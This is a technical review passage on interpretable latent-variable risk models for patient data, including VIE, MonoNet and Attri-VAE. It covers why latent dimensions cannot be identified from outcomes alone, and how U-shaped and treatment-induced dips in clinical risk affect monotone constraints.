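| Variant | Prior | Encoder | Head | Penalty for population mismatch | 5,000 patients | 10,000 patients | 20,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Bell curve | Normal | Ordinary network | Yes | 0.552 | 0.682 | 0.674 |
| Heavy tail | Heavy-tailed | Normal | Additive monotone | No | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.653 |
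| Heavy tail and flow | Heavy-tailed | Flow | Additive monotone | No | 0.511 | 0.551 | 0.665 |
| Implicit encoder | Heavy-tailed | Implicit | Additive monotone | Yes | 0.623 | 0.668 | 0.694 |
| VIE | Heavy-tailed | Flow | Additive monotone | Yes | 0.684 | 0.697 | 0.701 |

An implicit encoder turns the record and random noise into latent values, but gives no formula for their probability density. The penalty for population mismatch is an extra term that pulls the combined distribution of all patients' latent values towards the prior.

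The highest expected AUC was 0.704, the score of an "oracle" that used the simulation's true parameters. This limit is low because chance decides most of the simulated outcomes. VIE came close to the oracle's AUC with 20,000 patients, and its advantage over the baseline was greatest with 5,000 patients, or about 50 events.

### What the simulation says about the head

With 10,000 patients, VIE reached an AUC of 0.697, against 0.551 for a variant with the same heavy tail and flow but no mismatch penalty. Using a flow instead of an implicit encoder, with the other components unchanged, raised the AUC from 0.668 to 0.697. Without the penalty, the flow did worse than a normal encoder (0.551 against 0.599).

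No two variants differ only in the head, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the additive monotone head. The baseline is the only variant with an ordinary network as its head, and it is also the only one with a Gaussian prior. VIE differs from the baseline in its prior, encoder and head, so the head may have improved accuracy, made no difference, or even reduced accuracy by less than the other changes raised it.

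With 10,000 patients, two variants that had the head did much worse than the baseline. Their AUCs were 0.599 and 0.551, against 0.682, and their AUPRCs were 0.027 and 0.019, against 0.053. Both variants also lacked the baseline's mismatch penalty, so the comparison does not prove that the head is harmful. Xiu and colleagues suggest that these variants' latent values failed to match the heavy-tailed prior. The results show that the head cannot make up for a poorly matched latent space.

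VIE's AUC was 0.015 higher than the baseline's at this size. The AUCs had standard deviations of 0.036 for VIE and 0.030 for the baseline across the ten runs, so the difference is only about as large as its standard error. The differences with 5,000 and 20,000 patients, 0.132 and 0.027, were at least three times their standard errors.

One more variant would have settled the question. It would keep VIE's prior, flow and penalty but replace the head with an ordinary network.

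### Later work

No one appears to have independently re-tested VIE on patient data. Xiu's doctoral dissertation, *Improving Clinical Prediction Models with Statistical Representation Learning* (2021), includes VIE as a chapter with the same experiments. *Review of Disentanglement Approaches for Medical Applications* (2022) describes the model and attributes the claims of better generalisation and interpretability to Xiu and colleagues.

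The closest later model, by Qian and colleagues, has the same kind of head but a different prior and link. Chenyang Tao worked on both models, but the later study did not compare its model with VIE. It did compare two versions with the same bell-curve prior, one with the additive monotone head and the other with an ordinary network, a comparison missing from the simulation.

Qian and colleagues made the comparison on images and text. In the image task, the rare event was one handwritten digit, with 100 training examples against all the images of the other nine digits. They ran the task ten times for each digit. In the text task, they trained on 30,000 sports articles and 100 articles from another category. They also tested the models on altered data by rotating the images and exchanging 20% of the words between the two classes of article.

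| Test | AUPRC, additive monotone head | AUPRC, ordinary head | F1, additive monotone head | F1, ordinary head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Rotated digits | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0.17 |
| News | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| News with exchanged words | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.47 |

F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold, here a predicted probability of 0.5, and has a maximum of 1. The additive monotone head was better in every test, which is the best available evidence that it helps when events are scarce. The AUPRCs are high partly because half of the digit test images showed the event, so a random ranking would score about 0.5.

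Ordinary networks that also had to reduce each image or article to two numbers ranked the unaltered data at least as well as the complete model, which has a heavy-tailed prior. Their AUPRCs were 0.98 for digits and 0.98 to 0.99 for news, compared with 0.96 and 0.98 for the complete model. The complete model's advantage was in F1 and on the altered data. For rotated digits its AUPRC was 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the best competitor, and most of that gain came from the prior.

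The additive monotone head was also slow, because it has to integrate a network for every curve. Training and testing on the digits took about 295 seconds with it and 28 seconds with the ordinary head.

In the news task, raising the number of latent dimensions from two to five left the AUPRC almost unchanged (0.98 and 0.99) but cut F1 from 0.87 to 0.27. The model still ranked the articles well, but a probability threshold of 0.5 no longer classified them well.

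Qian and colleagues also applied their model to credit-card fraud and car crashes, but they reported only running times there, not accuracy, for the version without the head. None of their data were clinical, so the benefit of the head for patient records remains unmeasured.

### The four curves

Xiu and colleagues supported their claim of interpretability with plots of one trained model, which predicted death or intensive care among the Duke inpatients at a 1% event rate. For each of the model's four latent dimensions, they plotted the prior, the distribution of patients' latent values and the predicted risk, and compared the latent values of patients with and without the event.

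The curve for the first dimension rises, and that dimension's upper tail, which is heavier than a bell curve's, contains patients at higher risk. The other three curves fall. Xiu and colleagues call a dimension with a rising curve an "event stimulator" and one with a falling curve an "event blocker".

These names make the dimensions sound like causes, but reversing the sign of a latent dimension together with its curve would turn a "blocker" into a "stimulator" without changing any patient's risk. Reversing the sign of creatinine, however, would change what a high value means to a doctor.

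The plots show how risk changes along each dimension and where most patients lie, but they do not link the dimensions to any of the 73 inputs.

In their conclusion, Xiu and colleagues cite VIE's strong performance as evidence of better generalisation and better interpretability. Performance is relevant only to the first claim, because an uninterpretable model can also have a high AUC.

The experiments also did not test whether the curves are stable across training runs. Rong and colleagues checked this for their hypoglycaemia model by comparing curves from five runs, which was easy because the age curve always describes age. With VIE, the kidney-related part of the risk might appear in z₁ in one run, in z₃ with the sign reversed in the next, and across all four dimensions in a third. A researcher would first have to match the dimensions between runs, for example by correlating the latent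 values that each run gives to the same patients. If the correlation were still low after matching, the curves would describe one training run and not a lasting pattern in the patients.

The experiments also did not test whether the curves help clinicians. A study could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same predictions, some of them clearly wrong, showing only one group the four contributions, and measuring how often each group notices the errors.

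## What a latent dimension means

A latent risk curve is useful to a doctor only if its dimension means the same thing each time someone trains the model. Outcome data cannot guarantee this, and the additive monotone head barely helps. Researchers therefore have to give the dimensions meaning in other ways, for example by comparing them with measured variables or tying them to those variables during training.

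### An ordinary output layer is already additive and monotone

Most neural networks that predict a yes-or-no event end with a logistic output layer. If h₁ to hₖ are the values of the last hidden layer, the network computes

log-odds = b + w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ

In a network with a linear output layer, each term of the output is a straight line in one hidden value, rising if its weight is positive and falling if it is negative. The last hidden layer is therefore a set of latent dimensions with an additive monotone head on top. A network with 64 values in that layer has 64 monotone terms, but nobody considers it interpretable just because of them.

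Nguyen and colleagues use the same observation to show that MonoNet, their network with a monotone final block, can approximate any function that an unconstrained network with the same early layers can. The argument also applies to VIE, whose encoder could compute the whole score and pass it on as z₁. The head does not limit the risks a deep model can assign to patients, although it may help training find a better solution when events are scarce.

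It also reveals nothing about the inputs, because a rising curve for z₁ rules out no pattern in the measured variables.

### One number per patient

VIE computes a patient's risk as 1 − exp(−exp(H)), so the latent values affect the prediction only through the score H. Suppose a patient's four contributions are 1.5, −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, which add up to 0.9. Another encoder and head could give this patient contributions of 0.9, 0, 0 and 0. If the two models produce the same H for every patient, they fit the outcomes equally well.

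*A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) gives a general test for what accurate predictions can establish about the latent values. They can establish a property only if every combination of encoder and head that makes those predictions has it. Most properties of interest fail this test. For example, a designer could append the patient's postcode to the latent vector and give it a flat curve, and no prediction would change. A claim that the dimensions ignore where patients live, or that each one describes a single organ, therefore needs evidence other than accuracy.

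How much the outcomes determine about the latent dimensions depends on the number of outcome classes. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) studied classifiers in which the true log-odds are linear in some unknown factors. They proved that a network with enough latent dimensions, trained to the lowest possible loss, learns a linear mixture of the factors plus a part that the output layer ignores. With K classes, the labels can determine at most K − 1 mixtures. Labels for six diagnoses could determine up to five, but labels for death or survival determine only one, which is the score itself, so the outcome loss leaves the other three of VIE's four dimensions free.

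Zhou and Klindt also give conditions for recovering the individual factors. One set requires that each patient has only a few active factors and that patients with different factor values get different classifier outputs. A classifier for a single yes-or-no outcome cannot meet the second requirement. For example, if the true log-odds are 3k + i, where k is kidney impairment and i is inflammation, a patient with only kidney impairment (k = 1) and a patient with only inflammation (i = 3) both have log-odds of 3.

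### Rotating the latent dimensions

Training does not rely on the outcomes alone, because the prior also shapes the latent values. With the usual bell-shaped prior, this still leaves the dimensions undetermined. Take two latent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a model whose score, apart from a constant, is H = 2z₁. Now rotate the latent space by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

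Adding the two gives u₁ + u₂ = √2 z₁, so

H = 2z₁ = 1.41u₁ + 1.41u₂

Both versions are additive and monotone, and they predict the same risk for every patient. They explain the risks differently:

| Patient | z₁, z₂ | Score H | Contributions of z₁ and z₂ | u₁, u₂ | Contributions of u₁ and u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 0, 1.41 | 0 and 2 |
| B | 1, −1 | 2 | 2 and 0 | 1.41, 0 | 2 and 0 |
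| C | 0, 1 | 0 | 0 and 0 | −0.71, 0.71 | −1 and 1 |

In the original model, patients A and B are at high risk for the same reason, and patient C has no unusual risk factor. After the rotation, A and B are at high risk for different reasons, while C has a harmful factor and a protective one that cancel out.

Both versions fit the prior equally well. Its bell-shaped density depends only on the distance from the centre, which a rotation preserves, so u₁ and u₂ are also independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each patient's latent distribution rotates along with the axes, which leaves both Kullback–Leibler penalties unchanged. An encoder with a flow can represent the rotated distributions even when their dimensions depend on each other.

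Any other angle θ also works, and gives H = 2cos(θ)u₁ + 2sin(θ)u₂. At 30 degrees the two slopes are 1.73 and 1.00. At 120 degrees they are −1.00 and 1.73, so the first dimension now lowers the risk, and Xiu and colleagues would call it an "event blocker". The angle a training run ends up with depends on chance factors such as the random starting weights.

Curved effects rule out most rotations of the latent space. If the score contained z₁³, rewriting it in terms of u₁ and u₂ would produce products such as u₁²u₂, which an additive head cannot represent. But an encoder can also bend and stretch the space, which allows many more alternatives than rotation does.

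### What heavy tails can settle

VIE's prior has a heavy upper tail, so rotating it changes the distribution. Under the illustrative tail used earlier (ξ = 0.2 and σ = 0.4), about 18 patients in 100,000 have z₁ above 4 and z₂ between −0.5 and 0.5. After a 45-degree rotation, all of them have both u₁ and u₂ above 2.47. Under the prior, only about 5 in 100,000 would have both values that high, so the penalty for population mismatch favours the original axes.

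The evidence comes from very few people, about five patients in a cohort of 25,000 where one would be expected under the prior. It can also help rule out only rigid rotations and other linear mixtures. Independent component analysis, a classical method, can recover independent sources from a linear mixture if the sources are not normally distributed.

A flexible encoder can avoid this constraint. If the latent values match the prior, the encoder can replace each patient's first value with t, the prior value at the same percentile as the patient's score H. A patient at the 99th percentile of H, for example, receives 2.33, the prior's 99th percentile. The new values follow the prior exactly, including in the tail, and H is a rising function of t alone. The encoder can redefine the remaining dimensions in a similar way so that they follow the prior and are independent of t. The new model has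 one rising curve and three flat ones, but its predictions and penalties are the same as the original's. VIE's objective therefore does not favour four separate effects over a single "risk" dimension.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result for models that learn only from the inputs. For any prior with independent dimensions, whether Gaussian or heavy-tailed, there are infinitely many ways to redefine the latent values so that every new dimension depends on every old one while the overall distribution stays the same.

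The theorem does not rule out that real networks trained on real data might tend to learn meaningful dimensions anyway. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 autoencoders on seven sets of images whose true factors they knew, such as the position or shape of an object. They compared six methods designed to separate the factors, each at six penalty strengths and with 50 random seeds. The random seed and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They also found no reliable way to identify good models without knowing the true factors, which are unknown in hospital data.

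### What a decoder can settle

VIE's encoder may give the same latent values to a patient with kidney failure and a patient with pneumonia. A decoder that had to rebuild the record would prevent this, because it would need to return a high creatinine for one patient and a low oxygen level for the other.

Letzelter, Courrier and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Class Mixed Model Variational Autoencoders for Scalable Phenotyping of Health Trajectories*, explain how far data can determine the latent values of a clinical model with such a decoder. Their autoencoder sorts patients into groups with different courses of illness, and its prior is a mixture of normal distributions. They draw on a theorem by Kivva and colleagues, which shows when the data determine the latent values up to an affine map, meaning a linear mixture plus a shift. The theorem requires a decoder that is continuous and piecewise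 linear and never maps two latent points to the same record. The noise must also have a known distribution, and there must be at least as many measured markers as latent dimensions.

This is a large improvement on outcome data alone, but an affine map can still mix the dimensions so that they cannot be interpreted separately. For example, it can replace kidney impairment k and inflammation i with k + i and k − i. The patient groups, and each group's typical course in the units of the markers, do not depend on the choice of axes. A doctor could therefore trust a statement such as "creatinine rises over three days in this group" more than a statement about z₁.

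### Why the additive-decoder theorem does not apply

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) proved a stronger result in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, a title that could suggest the result covers models like VIE. They studied decoders that rebuild the data as a sum of parts, each of which depends on one latent dimension or one group of dimensions. For example, an image of two balls is the sum of an image of each ball. Such a decoder can recover the true factors even if they are not independent, although their order may change and their scales may be stretched unevenly.

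The proof depends on having many outputs. Suppose there are two true factors and the data are x = f₁(z₁) + f₂(z₂), where x is a list of measurements. A second model describes the same data with its own dimensions u₁ and u₂, so z₁ and z₂ are functions of u₁ and u₂. Because the second model is also additive, the effect of u₁ on every measurement must be the same whatever the value of u₂. In terms of derivatives,

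f₁′ × ∂²z₁/∂u₁∂u₂ + f₂′ × ∂²z₂/∂u₁∂u₂ + f₁″ × (∂z₁/∂u₁)(∂z₁/∂u₂) + f₂″ × (∂z₂/∂u₁)(∂z₂/∂u₂) = 0

Each measurement gives one equation of this form, and the equations share four unknowns, the factors that multiply f₁′, f₂′, f₁″ and f₂″. If at least four measurements respond differently enough, all four unknowns must be zero. Then (∂z₁/∂u₁)(∂z₁/∂u₂) = 0, so z₁ can depend on u₁ or u₂ but not both, and the same holds for z₂.

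Lachapelle and colleagues call the condition on the responses "sufficient nonlinearity". With one latent dimension per part, it requires at least two measurements per dimension. It fails if the decoder is linear, because f₁″ and f₂″ are zero and the equations do not restrict the last two unknowns. The theorem also requires the decoder to rebuild the training data exactly, different latent values to always give different data, and the model to have the right number of dimensions. The patients must not fall into separate clusters with nothing between them, or the learned dimensions could swap roles from one cluster to the next.

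VIE's head is additive, but its only output is H. Four dimensions would need at least eight outputs, and the single equation from H is far too few to exclude mixtures. The theorem also requires different latent points to have different outputs, but the head gives many points the same score. The score itself is never observed, because the data record only whether the event happened. The rotation example shows how mixtures can remain when these conditions fail. Its curves are straight lines, so its second derivatives are all zero and every angle satisfies the equation.

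Additivity helps when the conditions roughly hold. Lachapelle and colleagues trained autoencoders on images of two balls that moved up and down. Over ten runs, the average match between learned dimensions and true heights was 91.5 out of 100 with an additive decoder and 70.6 with an ordinary one, although both rebuilt the images well. A risk model could similarly include an additive decoder that rebuilds eight or more laboratory values. The guarantee would hold only approximately, because laboratory values contain noise that no decoder can rebuild.

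### MonoNet: naming units after training

Some researchers start with unnamed dimensions and look for names afterwards. In MonoNet, an unconstrained block of layers feeds a chosen "interpretable" layer, and every layer after that has positive weights. The learned multipliers described earlier set the direction of every effect.

Unlike VIE's head, the monotone block is not additive, because its layers mix the units before applying an activation. Suppose one neuron computes the sigmoid of h₁ + h₂. Raising h₁ from 0 to 1 increases its output by 0.23 when h₂ is 0, but by only 0.03 when h₂ is 3. Raising h₁ increases the output for every patient, but the size of the increase depends on h₂, so no single curve can show the effect of h₁.

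Nguyen and colleagues demonstrated the naming of latent dimensions on 81,075 immune cells, each measured for 13 surface markers. The network had to sort the cells into 20 types. It had three unconstrained layers of 16, 16 and 8 units, followed by two monotone layers of 32 units and 20 outputs. The 8-unit layer was the interpretable one.

To name a unit, they ranked the cells by how strongly each one activated it and compared the markers of the top 20% with those of the bottom 20%. They scored each marker with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the marker's cumulative distributions in the two groups. If 80% of the bottom cells but only 10% of the top cells were below some level of a marker, its score would be at least 0.7.

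The markers CD3, CD45RA, CD19 and CD38 scored highest for the fourth unit. Shapley values, which estimate how much each input moves the unit's value, gave the same four markers in a different order. A third method, which uses independence tests to search for causal links, selected CD3, CD33 and CD19. The fourth unit also raises the predicted chance that a cell is an immature B cell, and immature B cells do have high levels of CD19 and CD38.

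The agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the fourth unit detects only immature B cells. Among the cells that activated it most, the distribution of CD19 levels had two peaks, which suggests that the unit responds to a mixture of cell types. The match with known biology also partly reflects the accuracy of the whole network, since any accurate classifier must somehow connect those markers with that cell type. Nguyen and colleagues use the multipliers to infer both the sign and the strength of the connection between a unit and an output, but the multipliers leave out the positive weights in between, so only the sign is reliable.

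The same procedure can produce names that are hard to use. In an earlier version of the work, Nguyen and colleagues trained a network with a three-unit interpretable layer to predict which adults earned more than $50,000. The first unit's value was highest for women who had never married and lowest for married men, and the predicted chance of a high income fell as that value rose. Because the unit combines sex and marital status, its effect can't be attributed to either one alone.

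Accuracy on tabular data was close to that of two interpretable competitors: risk-slim, which builds simple scoring systems, and a decision tree. The figures are percentages of correct predictions, with the standard deviation over ten runs where reported.

| Dataset | MonoNet | Decision tree | risk-slim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 84.29 ± 0.16 | 82.16 | 75.31 |
| Mammography | 71.65 ± 7.67 | 76.29 | 53.61 |
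| Mushrooms | 96.01 ± 0.65 | 96.92 | 100.00 |
| Breast cancer | 95.79 ± 2.19 | 94.20 | 84.06 |
| Bank | 63.05 ± 1.41 | 57.49 | 61.30 |
| Immune cells | 90.2 | 88.85 | not applicable |

The tree for the immune cells was limited to five levels. An unrestricted tree with 17 levels reached 99.59%, but it was too deep to read.

For medical images, the interpretable units were the strongest responses of a single convolutional layer, which scans the image for small patterns. The comparison is with ResNet-18, a standard deep network for images, and with the best of the five competitors.

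| Images | MonoNet | ResNet-18 | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorectal tissue | 83.6 | 90.7 | 91.1 |
| Breast | 81.4 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Blood cells | 88.1 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
| Skin | 73.3 | 73.5 | 76.8 |
| Pneumonia | 81.6 | 85.4 | 94.6 |
| Organs | 79.5 | 93.5 | 93.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues describe these results as similar to those of ResNets, which is true for the skin images but not the organ images. The networks also differ greatly in depth, so the gaps between their results do not measure the effect of monotonicity.

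They also tested whether the monotone block helps sort the cells, since the unconstrained block could in principle do all the sorting. They grouped the cells by their values in each layer and measured how well the groups matched the predicted cell types. Agreement was lowest at the interpretable layer and rose through the monotone block. The later layers receive only the eight interpretable values, so they cannot add information about a cell, but they did separate the types more clearly. In this network, at least, the interpretable layer was not simply the final prediction in another form.

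### Attri-VAE: tying a dimension to a measurement

A designer can also give a dimension its meaning before training. Cetin, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Attri-VAE*, did this for heart scans by adding a term to the objective of a variational autoencoder. For every pair of patients in a training batch, the term compares the difference in a chosen latent dimension with the difference in a chosen measurement, such as the volume of the left ventricle:

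| tanh(δ(zᵢ − zⱼ)) − sign(aᵢ − aⱼ) |

Here a is the measurement and δ is a constant set to 10. Suppose one patient has a larger ventricle than another, and their latent values are 0.3 and 0.1. Then tanh(10 × (0.3 − 0.1)) = tanh(2) = 0.96, and the penalty is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. If the latent values were swapped, the penalty would be 1.96. The penalty depends on the order of the measurements and not on their size, so it pushes the latent dimension to rise with the measurement without forcing the relation to be linear.

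The model had 64 latent dimensions, a decoder that rebuilt the scan and an ordinary three-layer network that separated healthy hearts from those with a past heart attack. Cetin and colleagues trained it on 70 people and tested it on 30. They measured how well a single dimension predicted each measurement, with 1 as the maximum:

| Measurement | Attri-VAE | Same autoencoder without the extra terms |
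|---|---|---|
| Left ventricle volume | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| Wall thickness | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| Ejection fraction | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| Age | 0.93 | 0.12 |
| Smoking | 0.70 | 0.19 |

The right-hand column is a fair example of what happens without guidance. The measurements affected the latent values, but no dimension represented any of them.

Other dimensions still carried some of the same information. Another score compares the most informative dimension for a measurement with the second most informative, and would be 1 if only one dimension were informative. Attri-VAE scored 0.60, compared with 0.02 without the extra terms. In a risk model with an additive monotone head, part of the effect of ventricle volume could therefore pass through unnamed dimensions, much as correlated laboratory tests can share an effect (concurvity). The curve for the named dimension would then understate or overstate the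 effect of volume.

The best version classified 29 of the 30 test patients correctly. On 40 people from another dataset, half of them healthy, it classified only 23 correctly, where guessing would give 20. The second dataset used a different type of scan. Accuracy could have dropped because the named dimensions stopped following the measurements or because the classifier failed for another reason, and a doctor who relied on the names would need to know which.

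If a hospital already measures the variable, a feature-level curve is simpler and has no such problem. Tying a dimension to a measurement makes more sense when the measurement exists for the training patients but not for later ones. Ventricle volume is an example, because in this study it came from heart outlines supplied with the training scans.

### Monotone encoders

The models described so far constrain the path from the latent dimensions to the outcome. Krasnov and colleagues also constrained the path from the data to the latent dimensions, using their monotone spline network as both the encoder and the decoder of an autoencoder. They tested it on small artificial images of a bright ellipse, generated from three factors, the ellipse's width, height and brightness. The factors were monotone by construction, since increasing any of them never made a pixel darker.

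The table shows the best result for each type of network across three penalty settings. DCI measures whether each learned dimension depends on a single factor. Lower reconstruction error is better.

| Encoder and decoder | Rank correlation | DCI | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotone spline network | 83.0 | 72.6 | 12.1 |
| Smooth min-max network | 80.1 | 68.0 | 37.0 |
| Unconstrained spline network | 49.4 | 10.1 | 5.8 |
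| Ordinary network | 40.1 | 27.6 | 3.7 |
| Linear | 28.0 | 19.1 | 74.9 |

The rank correlation of 83.0 against 49.4 is weaker evidence than it looks. Krasnov and colleagues correlated the sum of each image's three learned values with the sum of its three true factors. Brightness ranged from 1 to 100, while width and height ranged from 1 to 10. If the sums used the original units, brightness accounts for about 98% of the variance of the true sum, so the score hardly measures whether the network found width and height. The DCI scores are better evidence, and they also favour the monotone networks by a wide margin. The unconstrained spline network and the ordinary network rebuilt the images more accurately than either monotone network, which confirms that good reconstruction does not imply meaningful dimensions.

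Krasnov and colleagues present the result as an alignment with known factors and do not claim that monotonicity makes the factors identifiable. The kidney example shows why it cannot do so in general. With true log-odds of 3k + i, a rule that every latent dimension must rise with every factor excludes z₂ = k − i. It still permits z₁ = k + i/2 and z₂ = k, because

2z₁ + z₂ = 2k + i + k = 3k + i

Every relation in this model is increasing, but z₁ is still a mixture. The monotonic constraint also suits patient records less well than it suits ellipses, because severe infection can either raise or lower the white cell count.

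### Checks for a latent risk curve

Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose tools for evaluating latent dimensions when the true factors are unknown, and test them on tabular and image data. They recommend training the model several times because one run may not be reproducible. The dimensions can change places between runs (label switching), so their procedure matches them across runs before combining the results. To find out what a dimension describes, they vary it while holding the others fixed and record how much each reconstructed feature changes. VIE has no decoder, so a researcher would instead have to change an input and record how the latent values respond.

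Before showing a latent risk curve to clinicians, a team could make these checks:

- Find out whether the model uses the dimension at all. If its average Kullback–Leibler penalty is close to zero, its values are mostly noise, and the curve describes nothing.
- Train a version with a single latent dimension. If it predicts new patients as well as the full model, the outcomes give no reason to believe in several separate effects.
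- Retrain with different random seeds, match the dimensions between runs, and compare the curves. Moderate correlations between matched dimensions are not reassuring. In the rotation example, each new dimension has a correlation of 0.71 with an old one, which is the lowest best match that any rotation of two dimensions can give. With four dimensions, it can be as low as 0.5.
- Compare each dimension with the measured variables, using patients whom the model did not see in training. Report every variable that is strongly related to it, including those that do not fit the proposed name, and repeat the comparison for each training run.
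- Repeat the comparison at another hospital. A dimension that follows creatinine in one hospital and age in the next should not carry a name, even if the model predicts well in both.

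## When observed risk is not monotone

A monotone curve suits a variable only if risk consistently rises or consistently falls as the variable increases, which is often not the case in patient records. For some variables, both very low and very high values are harmful. Others look safer at extreme values because doctors treat the sickest patients, so fewer of them die. The remedy depends on the cause, because a healthy middle range reflects how the body works, whereas a dip caused by treatment can hide a risk that would keep rising without it.

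### Variables that are harmful at both ends

Serum sodium, the concentration of sodium in the blood, is normally between about 135 and 145 mmol/L. Walsh, Browne and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of serum sodium concentrations, and effect modifiers on mortality*, followed 32,666 patients in the Irish health system for a median of 5.5 years, during which 5,114 died. Mortality was lowest for sodium between 139 and 144 mmol/L and was higher above and below that range. After adjustment for age, sex and other blood tests, patients below the normal range died at 1.8 times the rate of patients within it, and patients above it at 2.4 times the rate.

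Sodium is not an exception. Candel, Khoudja and colleagues (2022), in *Age-adjusted interpretation of biomarkers of renal function and homeostasis, inflammation, and circulation*, studied 94,974 emergency patients at three Dutch hospitals, 2.7% of whom died in hospital. They fitted a generalised additive model with interactions and found U-shaped curves for sodium, creatinine, white blood cells and haemoglobin. Only C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, had a curve that simply rose. Their adjusted odds ratios for three of the tests show how large the effect is at each end:

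| Blood test | Lowest band | Reference band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium (mmol/L) | 2.8 (below 125) | 1 (136–145) | 2.2 (above 145) |
| Creatinine (µmol/L) | 1.5 (50 or less) | 1 (51–100) | 2.6 (above 150) |
| White blood cells (10⁹/L) | 2.4 (4 or less) | 1 (4.1–8) | 2.7 (above 20) |

Muscle produces creatinine, so a very low value can be a sign of muscle loss or malnutrition rather than excellent kidney function. The creatinine row matters most for monotone models because "risk rises with creatinine" looks like the safest constraint a designer could choose.

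A monotone curve cannot fit both sides of a U-shaped risk. Suppose four equal groups of patients, ordered by sodium, have risks of 8%, 3%, 3% and 9%. The best rising fit is 4.7%, 4.7%, 4.7% and 9%, which underestimates the risk of patients with low sodium by almost half. The best falling fit is 8%, 5%, 5% and 5%, which underestimates the risk of patients with high sodium, also by almost half.

### Asthma and pneumonia

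*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of a treatment effect in a risk model. A US project in the mid-1990s tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. A rule-learning program found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their mortality below the average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher.

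Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients. The networks had presumably learned the asthma pattern too, and the team knew several ways to correct it, but nobody could tell which similar patterns the networks had learned. For example, if pregnant women had also received unusually intensive care, the networks might have underestimated their risk.

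### Dips in creatinine and sodium

In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) searched systematically for such patterns in four datasets. One covered pneumonia patients at 78 US hospitals in 1987 and 1988, with 46 variables per patient. The others were three versions of MIMIC, a public database of intensive-care patients at one hospital. They contain 24,509, 27,349 and 76,540 hospital stays and together span about three decades of care.

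They fitted additive models without any monotone constraint. Each shape function was a sum of small decision trees, which can represent sudden jumps as well as gradual changes. They repeated the fit on 100 resampled versions of the data to see which details were stable, then ran two tests on every curve. The first compared each jump with a straight line across the same stretch and measured how much better the jump explained the outcomes. The second looked for places where the slope changed sign. Of these, they reported only peaks, where risk rises and then falls, because a trough usually means that mid-range values are the healthiest.

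In the pneumonia data, a history of asthma was associated with 20% lower odds of death, chronic lung disease with 18% and a history of chest pain with more than 30%. In the newest version of MIMIC, the risk of death rose with creatinine up to about 3.5 mg/dL and then fell. Two common severity scores, APACHE II and SOFA, have a cut-off at 3.5 mg/dL. The use of continuous dialysis jumped at creatinine levels of 3 and 6 mg/dL, which is consistent with treatment causing the fall in risk.

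The sodium curve has both kinds of turn. Risk was low between 135 and 145 and rose on both sides, as the Irish and Dutch data would suggest. But it fell above 150, and patients above 155 had a lower risk than patients at 145. The records show that doctors gave more water and electrolytes to patients above 150.

Some patterns changed over the decades. The steep rise in risk with urea nitrogen shrank from the oldest records to the newest, and jumps in risk at ages 50, 55 and 60 smoothed out. A jump at 80 remained in all three versions, as did the dip for high sodium. The creatinine dip became stronger between the second version and the third. A model that learns such a dip therefore reflects the care one hospital gave in one period.

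### Is treatment the whole explanation?

Lengerich and colleagues suggest that the falling part of the creatinine curve may be an opportunity to help more patients. If dialysis helps patients with very high creatinine so much, it might also help those with moderately high values. They add that only prospective studies can establish this.

*Association between predialysis creatinine and mortality in acute kidney injury patients* (Chang, Wu et al., 2022) reports on 1,600 intensive-care patients with sudden kidney failure. Among patients with a creatinine below 4 mg/dL before dialysis, 44.9% died within 30 days, compared with 21.9% of those at 4 or above. Adjusting for other differences narrowed the gap but did not close it. Access to dialysis cannot explain the gap, because every patient received it. Patients with lower creatinine had more failing organs besides the kidneys, and 30% of them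 were overloaded with fluid, which dilutes creatinine, compared with 14% of the others.

The mix of patients may also differ along the curve. *Outcomes of Chronic Hemodialysis Patients in the Intensive Care Unit* (Chan and Ostermann, 2013) reviews a comparison in which 54.1% of patients who needed dialysis for sudden kidney failure died in intensive care, compared with 20.8% of those already on long-term dialysis. Long-term dialysis patients often have very high creatinine without being in immediate danger, so they can lower the observed risk at the upper end of the curve.

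Selection can also make a diagnosis appear to lower risk. In the neural additive model of Agarwal and colleagues, admission to intensive care for AIDS lowered the predicted risk of death. They reason that a patient admitted for AIDS was probably not admitted for something more dangerous. An additive model cannot distinguish treatment, patient mix and selection, because all three change the curve in the same way.

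### What a monotone constraint does to a dip

Treatment can make observed risk fall even where untreated risk rises. Suppose four equal groups of patients, ordered by increasing creatinine, would have risks of 5%, 15%, 25% and 36% without treatment. Doctors treat nobody in the first three groups but 80% of the fourth, and treatment cuts the risk of those treated to 6%. The observed risk in the fourth group is 0.2 × 36% + 0.8 × 6% = 12%, which is lower than the 25% in the third group.

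| Creatinine group | Risk without treatment | Observed risk | Risk under a rising constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
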